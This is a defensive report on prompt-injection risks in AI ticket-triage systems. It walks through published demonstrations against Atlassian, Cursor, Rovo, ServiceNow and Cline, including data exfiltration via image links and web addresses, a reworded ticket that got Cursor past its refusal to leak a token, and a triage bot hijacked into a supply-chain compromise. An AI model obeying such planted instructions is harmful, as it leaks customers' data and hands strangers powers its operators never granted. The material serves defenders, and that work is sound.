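| Plain-text display | No help | No help | No help | Disables links and images, but not phone numbers |
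| Fixed fields in place of prose | Helps for facts that have a field | Limits what the model can invent | Helps if company records fill the field | Leaves no room for a message |

Quotes are useful because ordinary code can check them. If the model has to attach the customer's exact words to each statement, the software can search the ticket for those words and reject the statement if they aren't there. No sentence in our ticket supports the statement about the new phone. But a matching quote only proves that someone wrote those words. "I did the identity check" is in the ticket, so the software also has to show that the customer wrote it.

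The agent must see the quote itself, not just a link to it. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was right and another wrong.

A second model could compare the summary with the ticket, but current evidence that this works is mixed. Ramnath and colleagues asked four models to find claims that had been restated as facts. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on summaries with and without the error, so guessing scores 50 percent. GPT-5 scored 78 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57 percent, and the two open models scored 52 and 57 percent. Even GPT-5 would not replace the agent, though it would be a helpful extra check.

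An agent can find a fact that the model left out only by reading the original text. Asking for more complete summaries helps a little. In tests by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, a prompt aimed at the known gaps raised average coverage by 3.6 points, mostly by making the summaries longer. At Airbnb, a filter for trivial notes made the summaries about a quarter shorter but reduced completeness from 0.901 to 0.868. The customer's message in our ticket has fewer than 100 words, so the desk could show messages of that length in full and save summaries for long threads. For planted text, the agent needs to see the text as the model received it, with any invisible passages marked, because the ordinary view of the email would show a blank space.

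Displaying summaries as plain text is easy and worthwhile, since a summary rarely needs a working link. It would not have stopped the Gemini demonstration, which relied on a phone number. Figueroa suggests scanning the output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and visually separating the AI's text from quoted material. At a support desk, the scan would also flag many legitimate summaries, because customers leave callback numbers and report security problems. The software could instead take contact details from the customer's record and mark any others as unverified.

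Fixed fields are the least flexible option. A form might have fields for the request, the affected product and any sign of account theft, each with a short list of values. An attacker can still push the model towards a wrong value, as with labels, but can't make it display a notice. Every list needs an "unknown" option, or the model will have to guess when a ticket is empty. A form also has no place for unanticipated facts, so support staff still need the original text beside it.

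The identity field should not come from the model. If the company records identity checks in its own system, the software can copy the result from there, with the date and the name of the employee who did the check. For our customer, the field would show "no check on record", regardless of what is written in the ticket.

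## Leaks from the records the model can read

An attacker can use planted text to extract the support desk's records, as well as to put a message in a summary. A triage model with no decision authority may still read other customers' tickets, internal notes and passwords that people have pasted into support threads, and an attacker who obtains them can use them without the model deciding anything.

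### Three conditions for theft

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection if the model can read private data, its prompt contains text from strangers, and something it produces can reach the attacker. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*. The only way he knows to avoid such attacks is to remove one of the three conditions.

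Suppose a stranger sends our software company a ticket about invoices, with a hidden passage meant for the model. The ticket system finds five similar past tickets and adds them to the prompt to help the model draft a reply. One of them contains another customer's billing address. The hidden passage leads the model to copy that address into the draft, and a support agent sends the draft to the stranger. This breaks no access rule, because the ticket system was allowed to read the old ticket and the agent was allowed to send the reply.

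Whether information is private depends on who receives it. A customer may read their own messages but not the internal notes that staff attach to the same ticket. If the customer forwards a thief's email, the thief has written part of the prompt but shouldn't see the rest, including the customer's own message.

A support desk has to accept text from strangers, and most desks also give the model some private data. Whether an attacker can steal that data then depends on the channels through which it can leave, and a desk can have several that nobody planned.

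### Ways out of a support desk

| Way out | How the data reaches the attacker | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Comment the requester can see | The software posts the model's text on the ticket, and the attacker reads it there | Nothing, if the software posts automatically |
| Draft reply | The reply goes to the attacker as an ordinary email | Send it |
| Web address the software opens | The address contains the data, and the attacker's server records it | Nothing |
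| Image the software loads | The image's address contains the data | Open the page that shows the image |
| Field copied to another system | A rule copies a note or summary to a place the attacker can read | Nothing |

Comments and replies travel through the desk's normal channels, so a firewall that monitors for connections to unfamiliar servers would not flag them. A support agent may catch stolen data in a draft, but only if they recognise that it belongs to someone else.

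Opening a web page also sends information out, because the browser or program has to send the server the address it wants. That address can end in a customer's phone number, which an attacker who controls the server can read even if the page is empty.

Images can leak data the same way. Many models format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which a line of text can stand for an image at a given address. Help-desk software that displays the image must first request it from that address. This can happen even if the model has no web tool. Showing the summary as plain text avoids the problem.

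Copied fields are easy to forget because somebody may have set up the copying long before the desk had a model. For example, a two-way link between Zendesk and Jira, Atlassian's program for tracking work, can turn a developer's comment into one the customer can read. Chat channels can also leak data. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* describes tests in which an AI posted a web address in a chat and the messaging app fetched it to make a preview, which sent the data in the address to the attacker. A desk that posts ticket summaries in a staff channel could leak data this way even if its model can't open a web page.

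A sender can extract a little data through the label alone if the desk's automatic reply names the chosen category. With 16 categories, each reply can reveal log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so five tickets would be enough in principle, provided the model followed a coding scheme without mistakes and the same code was in the prompt every time. A message of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 2,000 tickets, so labels are a poor way to extract anything longer than a code. A desk can prevent this leak by leaving the category out of its replies.

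### Demonstrations on Atlassian's software and on Cursor

The best-documented cases are demonstrations by security companies, and none reports a theft by a real attacker. The companies all have something to sell, and none says how often its attack succeeds. Their reports are good evidence that data can leak by these routes, but they don't show how common such thefts are.

The case closest to ticket triage involves Jira Service Management, Atlassian's support desk product. In May 2025, Atlassian launched a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting language models to other software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. The following month, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), from the security company Cato Networks, demonstrated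 an attack that began with a ticket submitted as an outside customer. A support engineer used a Claude model to process the ticket. The model had the engineer's access, so it could read internal data that the customer had no right to see, and it wrote that data back into the ticket, where the customer could read it.

All three conditions were present. The ticket contained a stranger's text, the engineer's access supplied the private data, and the data could leave through the same ticket. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2025) calls this a classic example of the combination. The customer never connected to the MCP server, and an engineer could start such an attack by asking for something as ordinary as a summary.

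Cato's report mentions no fix or reply from Atlassian. In an undated note to customers, Atlassian warns that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and lists prompt injection among the risks of using MCP. It isn't clear whether the note responds to Cato. Waizel and colleagues recommend a rule that blocks or flags MCP requests to create, add or edit anything. In their demonstration, blocking those requests would have prevented the leak while still letting the engineer read a summary.

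Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025, describes how a support ticket can reach a developer's AI agent. Developers can connect Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to Jira so that it reads the tickets assigned to them. Zenity Labs points out that many companies automatically copy support tickets from Zendesk into Jira, so Cursor can end up reading an email from a stranger. Zenity Labs began its tests with tickets already in Jira and did not test the email step, which it describes only as a common setup.

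In the first test, Cursor refused to look for secret keys in the project's files. After the researcher reworded the ticket, Cursor found an access token and sent it out. The second test used dummy cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the computer. Cursor refused several more tickets before one led it to find the credentials and prepare a web request containing them. The researcher had turned off automatic execution as a precaution, so Cursor never sent the request.

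The private data here belonged to the developer, and it could leave through a web request or a comment on the ticket. A triage model with no access to secrets can therefore still pass a dangerous ticket to a tool that does have access. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) describes the pattern slightly more broadly, as untrusted input, access to sensitive data and an AI agent that can act. That description also covers damage that doesn't involve sending data out, such as deleting a file.

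Cursor's developers replied to Zenity Labs within three days that this was a known issue. They advised users to connect only to MCP servers with trusted content and to keep sensitive files out of the AI agent's reach. Willison thinks the advice about trusted content is hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. A company whose support desk sends tickets to Jira would have to disconnect Cursor from those tickets to follow that advice.

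The most recent case concerns Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, which can search a company's Jira, its internal documents in Confluence, and connected programs such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Two security companies found separate ways to steal data through Rovo and published their reports two days apart in August 2026.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a file containing hidden text and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo collects tickets and documents, adds their contents to a web address and opens it, and the attacker reads the contents in the server's records. A user who later reopens the chat sees suggested ticket updates and no trace of the theft. The attack also worked with Rovo's web search turned off, because that setting did not remove the separate tool that opens addresses.

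PromptArmor calls this a "zero-click" attack. The Hacker News (2026) disputes the term because somebody still has to give Rovo the file and ask for help. The difference matters less at a support desk, where agents open strangers' messages all day. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack only with a file, but says the hidden text could also come from a support ticket.

The attack in Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) used a link rather than a file or ticket. One click by a signed-in user opened Rovo with the attacker's instructions already entered and ran them, using that user's access to reach private data. Varonis emphasises a built-in research tool that browses the web as the way to send the data out. According to The Hacker News, the record on Bugcrowd, a service through which researchers report flaws, instead describes a request for an image whose address contained the data. That test extracted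 a secret key from a Confluence page.

Atlassian fixed the link flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026, and the person who reported it confirmed the fix. The other flaw was still open when PromptArmor published its report on 5 August, more than two months after telling Atlassian about it. The Hacker News found no confirmation of a fix as of 8 August, and neither report mentions whether the July change affected this flaw.

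Atlassian told SecurityWeek that it was investing in further protection, and it advised customers to check that any content they give its apps comes from a trusted source (*Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*). An office worker can sometimes do that, but a support desk has to read messages from people it doesn't know.

### Leaks without an attacker

An accidental leak requires only private data and a way for it to reach outsiders. In June 2025, the project-management company Asana announced that a bug in its MCP server had exposed customers' data to other organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the Cato test.

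A model can also cause a leak when all the software works correctly. Suppose the example company's model is drafting a reply about a late invoice and retrieves another customer's past ticket with nearly the same question. The old answer included that customer's order number, and the model copies it into the draft along with the explanation. A support agent would probably notice a wrong name at the top of the draft, but is less likely to notice a wrong order number in the third paragraph because they may assume it came from this customer's record.

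Internal notes can leak in the same way. If a support agent writes in one that a ticket looks malicious, and the model reads the note, the model's draft reply could mention a security review when explaining the delay. That would warn the attacker, even if staff follow a rule like GitLab's and say nothing themselves.

Pasted credentials are a particular danger because they remain useful after the ticket closes. Suppose 2 percent of the desk's past tickets contain a password or secret key, and the model receives five past tickets with each new one. If the secrets are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of the five contains a secret is

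1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096.

At 1,000 tickets a day, about 96 prompts would contain somebody else's secret. Most would do no harm, because the model would not normally repeat the secret, but any of them could leak through an attack or a faulty draft. A scan that cleaned nine in ten of the affected tickets would reduce the number to about 10 a day. The true figure could be higher for login problems, because customers who can't log in are more likely to paste a password, and a search for similar tickets would put their messages in one another's prompts.

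### How much the model needs to read

The example desk receives 365,000 tickets a year. The number that one successful injection could expose depends mainly on what the model can read.

| What the model can read | Tickets in reach after a year | What the desk gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The current ticket | 1 | Duplicate detection, and history that the customer doesn't mention |
| The current ticket and five similar ones | 6 | Anything the search did not find |
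| Everything the support agent can open | Up to 365,000 | Nothing |

The last column is reasoning about what triage requires, and a desk would have to measure the losses on its own tickets.

The current ticket may be enough for routing. The bank classifiers that Tuggener and colleagues tested usually found the right team from the ticket's text alone. They were trained on past tickets but could output only a team's name, so they could not repeat an old message. But an LLM further trained on past tickets may repeat parts of them if it also writes summaries.

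A model limited to one ticket can't recognise duplicates. Ten reports of the same outage look like ten small faults, and the model may rank them all too low. Its summary also can't mention that the customer has written twice before. Ordinary code can fill some of these gaps by giving the model a few chosen facts, such as the customer's product and the number of similar tickets in the last hour. The product name would have helped with TickIt's example of errors on "instances".

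Retrieving past tickets gives the model more information, including how someone solved the same problem before, but it also brings in more text from strangers. An attacker could submit a ticket about login trouble in March, with instructions for the model in it, and wait for the system to retrieve it when a customer reports the same problem in April. A comment on the April ticket would go to that customer, so the attacker would need another way to receive the leaked data, such as an image or web address that points to the attacker's server.

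A support desk can restrict which records it retrieves for the model. If the search covers only the same customer's tickets, the model can still use that customer's history but can't connect reports of a wider outage. The desk can instead retrieve only the category, team and outcome of similar tickets. The model should still be able to help with most routing, but it can't reuse a good explanation in a draft. Removing names, addresses and secrets from old tickets keeps the explanations but may also remove something useful, as happened when an LLM tidied the bank tickets.

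The risk also depends on whether ordinary code or the model runs the search. If code selects five past tickets before the model starts, planted text can't make the model fetch a sixth. An attacker can still choose words that bring up certain tickets, but 20 attempts would expose at most 100 of them. If the model can run its own searches, a single planted passage might lead it to search the whole archive for passwords.

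A model with the support agent's full access can write the most complete summary, because it can check orders, internal documents and earlier conversations. If the model lacks that access, the agent has to open those records, which takes time but happens only when the case requires it. Vendors often restrict an assistant to what its user may see, as Atlassian does with Rovo. This protects a great deal when the user has narrow access, but a support agent can often open almost any customer's ticket, so the model can still read most of the archive. Varonis advises companies to disconnect programs that Rovo doesn't need and to block its access to legal, personnel and financial records entirely.

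### Removing one condition

Data theft fails if any one condition is missing, even when the model follows the planted text. A filter only lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, and the attacker can keep sending tickets. A model with no private data can't leak any, however many tickets the attacker sends. It can still choose the wrong label, because that requires only text from a stranger.

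One way to keep private data from the model is to give it the requester's access instead of the support agent's. A customer who manipulates the model then learns only what they could already read. But limiting access doesn't protect the customer from other people's text in their ticket. In the longer "Can't log in" example, the thief wrote the second forwarded email. If the summary could load images, a hidden passage in that email could make the model use an image to send the customer's message to the thief, so the desk would also have to block images.

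A support desk has to accept text from strangers, but it can keep that text away from any model that can read private records. One model could read only the ticket and fill in a few fixed fields, such as the product and the type of problem. Ordinary code would then use those fields to find the records for the support agent. Replacing the fields with a free-text summary wouldn't be safe if another model with wider access reads it, because text planted in the ticket can survive in the summary.

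Blocking the routes by which data can leave keeps the most useful information available to the model, but the desk has to find every route. It would need to show output as plain text, save the model's notes where only staff can read them, remove every tool that opens web addresses, and stop rules from copying the notes elsewhere. Draft replies need separate treatment because they are meant to be sent to the requester. The desk could write them with a model that reads only what the requester may see. Varonis warns that when one trusted route is blocked, attackers look for the next, and mentions an assistant that had no internet access but still leaked data through trusted services and the user's browser.

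A setting's name is weak evidence that a route is closed, as Rovo's web-search switch showed. A desk can test this by putting an invented customer in a test system and having staff ask the model to send that customer's details to a server the desk controls. If the details arrive, a route is open, but if they don't, the model may just have refused this time. Somebody therefore still has to go through the list of tools, display settings and copying rules.

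## Technical permissions that exceed the triage role

If a triage model has more access than its job requires, it can also make changes, sometimes far outside the support desk, even if the company describes it as "only triage".

### The model that sorted Cline's issues

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. Its users report faults on the code-hosting site GitHub by opening issues, which work like tickets in a public queue. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up a Claude model to read, analyse and respond to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the model by opening an issue.

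The model ran as a job in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks on temporary computers. The job used a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), this token could read the code and edit issues but not change the code. Anyone who checked only the token would have judged it suitable for triage.

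However, the maintainers had also given the model general-purpose tools, including one that could run any command on the job's computer. The issue's title went straight into the prompt. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker could write a title that led the model to run a program of the attacker's choice. Khan (2026), *Clinejection*, reports that this worked in every attempt on a copy of the project but doesn't give the number of attempts. Rizwan concedes that the setup amounted to letting every GitHub user run commands on the job's computer.

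At that point an attacker would control a temporary computer with a restricted token and Cline's paid API key for Claude. The greater danger came from the cache, where GitHub Actions jobs keep files for reuse. The triage job shared its cache with a job that built and published a test version of Cline every night. If an attacker used the triage job to plant altered files in the cache, the nightly job could load them and run the attacker's program.

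The nightly job had credentials for npm, a registry of software packages that developers install, and for two marketplaces for editor extensions. Those credentials could publish Cline's regular releases as well as its test versions, because both marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release. A model that was supposed to sort issues could therefore have given a stranger a way to replace the software on developers' computers.

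### From the first report to an unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote again a week later, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and tried a last time on 7 February, when he received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

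Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan explains that staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which told him the next day that it had revoked every old token.

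At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to the advisory in GitLab's database, Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as withdrawn at 11:30, so the unauthorised version was current for about eight hours. It was the normal program with one added instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer.

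The security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). The number of people affected may be lower, because automated build systems also download packages. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install because it can run commands and stay active in the background. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, rates the impact as low because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service (The Hacker News, 2026). Plate's assessment fits this incident better, because Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do once it is running. Still, SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that the same method could have delivered a program that steals passwords.

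Cline required human approval for production releases, and told Khan on 10 February that this had reduced its exposure. The approval step didn't stop version 2.3.0, which Likhith found had been published by hand from a user account, unlike earlier releases, which came from the project's automated release process. Under Cline's policy, only its maintainers could decide to publish, but anyone holding the token could publish without them.

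### What is known about how the token was taken

Khan and Rizwan agree about the flaw, the unanswered reports and the failure to revoke the token, but Rizwan says less about the theft. He explains how an attacker "could" have reached the publishing credentials, then moves on to the unauthorised release. He credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, but doesn't describe those signs or say how the token left Cline's systems. He also leaves out the anonymous email and Cline's mistaken assurance, both of which Khan records.

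Khan reports that several nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in an unusual way that matched the traces left by a cache-tampering tool he had written and published. He concluded that somebody had tampered with the cache. He considers the triage model the most obvious way in, but calls it "unclear" whether the attacker used it.

Using public GitHub records, Bargury (2026) found in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that an unknown account had opened an issue with an injection in its title on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and retitled it "user error". The injection resembled tests Khan had run in a publicly visible copy of the project. Khan denies owning the account, and in an update quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* he says he did no overt testing on Cline's real project.

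Bargury couldn't recover the program that the injection was meant to run. In his report, he still attributes both the theft and the release to this account with "high confidence" and suggests that its owner was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. His working notes, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave open whether somebody else published the release.

| Step | How well established | Evidence |
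|---|---|---|
| An issue title could make the model run commands | Established | Khan's tests on a copy, and Cline's confirmation |
| Somebody sent such a title to the real model | Established | Public records that Bargury recovered |
| Somebody tampered with the cache | Likely | The unusual failures Khan found |
| The token was stolen through the triage model and nightly job | Inferred | The access and timing fit, but no published log shows the theft |
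| Somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 | Established | Cline's investigation |
| One person did all of this | Unknown | Bargury's report and notes differ |

Later accounts often leave out the uncertainty about how the thief got the token. The Hacker News writes that the attack Khan described is exactly what happened, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also states that the publisher exploited the same flaw. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed this. It is reasonable to infer that the thief used the flaw, but a defender doesn't need to settle the question, because Cline confirms that the route existed for seven weeks.

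### Other AI agents as extra permissions

A triage model without powerful tools may still be able to use another AI agent's tools. The security company AppOmni demonstrated this with Now Assist, a set of AI features from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for support tickets.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, created a ServiceNow user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. That user submitted a ticket containing instructions for any AI agent that read it. When an administrator had the ticket processed, an agent meant for categorising tickets called a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied text from a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

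Costello got agents to leak data, send emails and give a user administrator rights. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors AI agents, doesn't say how many attempts the attacks took. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

The attack depended on Now Assist agents running, by default, with the privileges of the person who starts them. The attacker had almost no access, but the administrator who used an agent to process the ticket had a great deal. A ticket that is harmless when a junior support agent opens it could therefore be dangerous when a manager does.

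It also depended on three defaults: the available language models could find and call on other agents, agents deployed in the same place automatically joined one team, and a newly published agent was visible to the rest of its team. So a colleague who adds a record-editing agent to that team gives the categorising agent a new way to change records without opening the categorising agent's settings.

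ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working "as designed", according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. AppOmni also found that an attacker could impersonate a user by knowing their email address. ServiceNow treated this as an ordinary flaw and fixed it. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited it before the fix.

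ServiceNow's answer is defensible, since the feature is meant to let agents cooperate, and no agent exceeded the access its settings gave it. Costello also called the result "expected behavior" in The Hacker News (2025), but he thinks the feature should be off by default. For a support desk, the main consequence of "as designed" is that security updates won't remove the risk, so an administrator has to find these settings and change them.

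### Downstream rules that act on a label

Even a model with no tools and no other agents to call on can trigger real actions through downstream rules. Many of these rules may be older than the model. Letting a rule act on the ticket's category seemed safe when a support agent who had read the ticket chose it. If the model later takes over the category field, the same rule acts without that human decision.

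The three rules below are invented, as are their figures, but each uses only the kind of automation that ticket systems commonly offer.

Suppose the company automatically refunds charges of up to $30 when a ticket is categorized as "duplicate charge". A support agent used to check the customer's payments before choosing this category, but the triage model chooses it from the ticket's text. If the model miscategorizes five tickets a day from honest customers this way, and the average refund is $25, the company loses $125 a day, or about $45,600 a year. Few customers will report an unexpected refund.

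The $30 limit applies to each ticket, not to the total. If one attempt in five succeeds, a dishonest customer gains an average of $5 per ticket, so 200 tickets from different accounts would bring in $1,000. The model officially has no authority over money, but in practice this label puts the desk at level 4, where the model acts on accounts or money. The other labels may leave it at level 2.

Permission to set a ticket's status can let the model close tickets indirectly. For example, a support desk may let the model mark tickets that lack information as "waiting for customer", which triggers a rule that sends the customer a reminder and closes the ticket after three days without a reply. If the model wrongly chooses this status for 10 tickets a day, and 3 in 10 of those customers don't reply in time, the rule closes three unsolved tickets a day, or about 1,100 a year.

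The delay makes the cause hard to see, because the ticket's history shows that a rule closed it on Thursday when the customer didn't reply, and the model's mistake on Monday looks like a routine update. In the "Can't log in" example, the reminder might go to the thief's recovery address instead of the customer.

Suppose marking a ticket "urgent" also calls the engineer on duty at any hour. The example desk's model flags about 58.5 tickets a day. If tickets arrive evenly around the clock, about 19.5 of those flags come during an eight-hour night, and only three of them are real emergencies. An engineer woken that often for three emergencies may soon start silencing the phone.

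A missed urgent ticket causes harm in the opposite way, because the rule never runs. The model misses one a day, so on average nobody is woken for one real emergency every three nights. Checking only what a label can trigger would overlook this, so the desk also has to ask what fails to happen when the label is missing.

Rules can also trigger one another. Suppose one rule closes tickets labelled "spam", and another blocks any sender who has had three tickets closed as spam. Someone could approve each rule separately without noticing that three wrong labels can stop a customer from contacting the company. The model may well mislabel all three tickets, because the customer probably writes in a similar style each time.

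### How to find hidden authority

The law firm Reed Smith summarises interagency guidance under which organisations should confirm what privileges their AI agents have. This check is a sensible start, but it would not have been enough at Cline, where the triage job's own token was restricted. A support desk also has to trace which software acts on the model's output.

The first list covers everything the model's process can write, and everyone and everything that reads it. Outputs include labels, summaries, draft replies, files, caches, log entries and messages to other agents. Readers include support agents, downstream rules, other companies' systems and scheduled jobs. When a reader changes something, its output goes on the list too.

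The second list should record every credential in the model's environment and what it allows, even if the model never uses it. This includes keys stored on the same computer, the access of anyone who can start the model, and the credentials of any software that acts on the model's output. ServiceNow's documentation separates who may start an agent, whose identity it runs under, and which roles it may use. The desk should record all three for the case where the agent is started by whoever has the most access among those who might start it.

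The relevant measure is how much harm the worst output accepted by the software would cause, whether or not the model is likely to produce it. For a category field, that output is the most harmful label on the list, applied to the ticket where it does the most damage. For a tool that runs commands, it could be any command.

The answer for the example company might look like this:

| What the model can write | Who or what acts on it | Worst permitted output | Result with no one confirming it |
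|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Refund rule | "Duplicate charge" on a false claim | The company pays |
| Status | Closing rule | "Waiting for customer" on a theft report | The ticket closes unsolved |
| Priority | Paging rule | "Normal" during an outage | Nobody wakes up |
| Summary | A coding agent that receives copied tickets | Planted instructions | Anything that agent's tools allow |
| Temporary files | A scheduled job on the same server | A changed program | Anything that job's credentials allow |

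The first three rows have a limited worst case, because a rule that reads a label can only do what its author wrote. The refund rule can pay the wrong person, for example, but it can't delete the customer database. A job that runs files from the model's process has no such limit, and an agent that may follow instructions in a summary should be treated the same way. The desk has to assume that an attacker could use every permission the job or the agent has.

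A desk can work through the lists in steps. Let *R*₀ contain only the triage process. At each step, add everything that acts, without a person's confirmation, on something already within reach:

*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ {*y* : *y* acts without confirmation on something that a member of *R*ₙ can write}.

The desk stops when a step adds nothing new. At Cline, *R*₀ was the triage job, *R*₁ added the nightly job because the two shared a cache, and *R*₂ added the computers that installed Cline's updates automatically. An inventory of only the triage job's credentials would have stopped at *R*₀, listing a restricted token and the key for Claude. For Now Assist, *R*₁ included every agent on the same team, each with the access of whoever started the process.

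The lists can omit effects that their writers don't know about, so the desk should also test what each permitted value does. It can copy its rules into a test system with dummy payments, create tickets with each value, and record everything that changes. With 20 categories, 4 priorities and 5 statuses, trying each value once takes 29 tickets, but some rules act only on combinations of values. Trying every combination takes 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 tickets, which a short program can create. The tickets have to stay in the test system longer than the longest delay in any rule, or the test will miss actions like the closure after three days.

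Credentials need a similar test. Cline's staff trusted a management page that didn't show the exposed token. Since the incident, Cline tests whether an old credential has stopped working. A support desk that believes its model can't issue refunds can check this by using the model's account to request one in the test system.

This work can be hard to finish in a large company. Fortune (2026) reports a story told at a ServiceNow conference about a bank's technology chief who had built 30 AI agents. He couldn't deploy any of them because he couldn't answer basic questions about what they had access to or whether they worked as intended. The story is second-hand and comes from a software company's event, but the obstacle is plausible. At a support desk, one team may own the model, another the refund rule and a third the server, and each sees only its own part.

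The desk can divide the work by giving each downstream rule a named owner, who has to decide whether the rule would still be acceptable if a stranger chose the label. A rule that adds a ticket to a weekly report probably would be. The refund rule would not, so its owner has to require either a check of the payment record or a person's confirmation before the model takes over that field.

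## How far human confirmation corrects the model

The owner of the refund rule can require a support agent to confirm each refund. The agent can then stop a wrong refund, but only if they notice that it is wrong. An agent who confirms 200 suggestions a day, nearly all of them right, may let most of the wrong ones through.

### The error left after review

Let *e* be the share of the model's suggestions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts, and *b* the share of right suggestions that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the reviewer replaces every rejected wrong suggestion with the right one, the share of errors left after review is

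*e*·*a* + (1 − *e*)·*b*.

Suppose the model is wrong 20 percent of the time and the reviewer changes 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the reviewer accepts 70 percent of the wrong suggestions, the remaining error is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.156, or 15.6 percent. If the reviewer accepts only 20 percent of them, it is 5.6 percent. At 1,000 tickets a day, that is 156 wrong results in the first case and 56 in the second, although the reviewer has the same authority in both.

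The assumption about replacements is optimistic. An agent who rightly rejects "password reset" may choose "billing" when the ticket belongs under "account security". If one correction in four is wrong, the 5.6 percent rises to 9.6 percent.

Human review can increase the error rate. If a model is wrong only 5 percent of the time, and a reviewer accepts 70 percent of its wrong suggestions and replaces 2 percent of its right ones with wrong ones, the final error rate is 5.4 percent. The review may still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are serious and the ones it adds are trivial.

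People may also check less carefully as the model improves. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, which found that workers often put in less effort when their AI tools got better. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 20 to 10 percent, but the reviewer relaxes and accepts 70 percent of wrong suggestions instead of 20 percent. The error rate after review would rise from 5.6 to 8.8 percent.

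### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

Researchers studied automation bias long before language models existed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the concept to aviation research, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, credits Mosier and Skitka with introducing it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises that review as finding that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about. The evidence on time pressure is less consistent, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that its effect may depend on the task.

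*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a support agent confirms the label "password reset" on a theft report. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when nobody checks the unflagged tickets for an urgent one. Most experiments measure errors of commission, but errors of omission do more harm at a support desk.

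### What people do with wrong suggestions

One of the largest measured effects comes from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Reading a mammogram resembles triage in that the radiologist picks a category from a short list. The participants rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

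| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong after a wrong suggestion. However, the product was imaginary, and the table doesn't compare these results with unaided reading, so it can't show how many of the errors the suggestions caused. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made accuracy lower than it was without help. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often.

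*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment on identifying aeroplanes, found much less deference. The 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9 percent. These figures appear to be shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so the share of wrong advice that people accepted was probably higher. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' training may have made them harder to mislead, but it didn't seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

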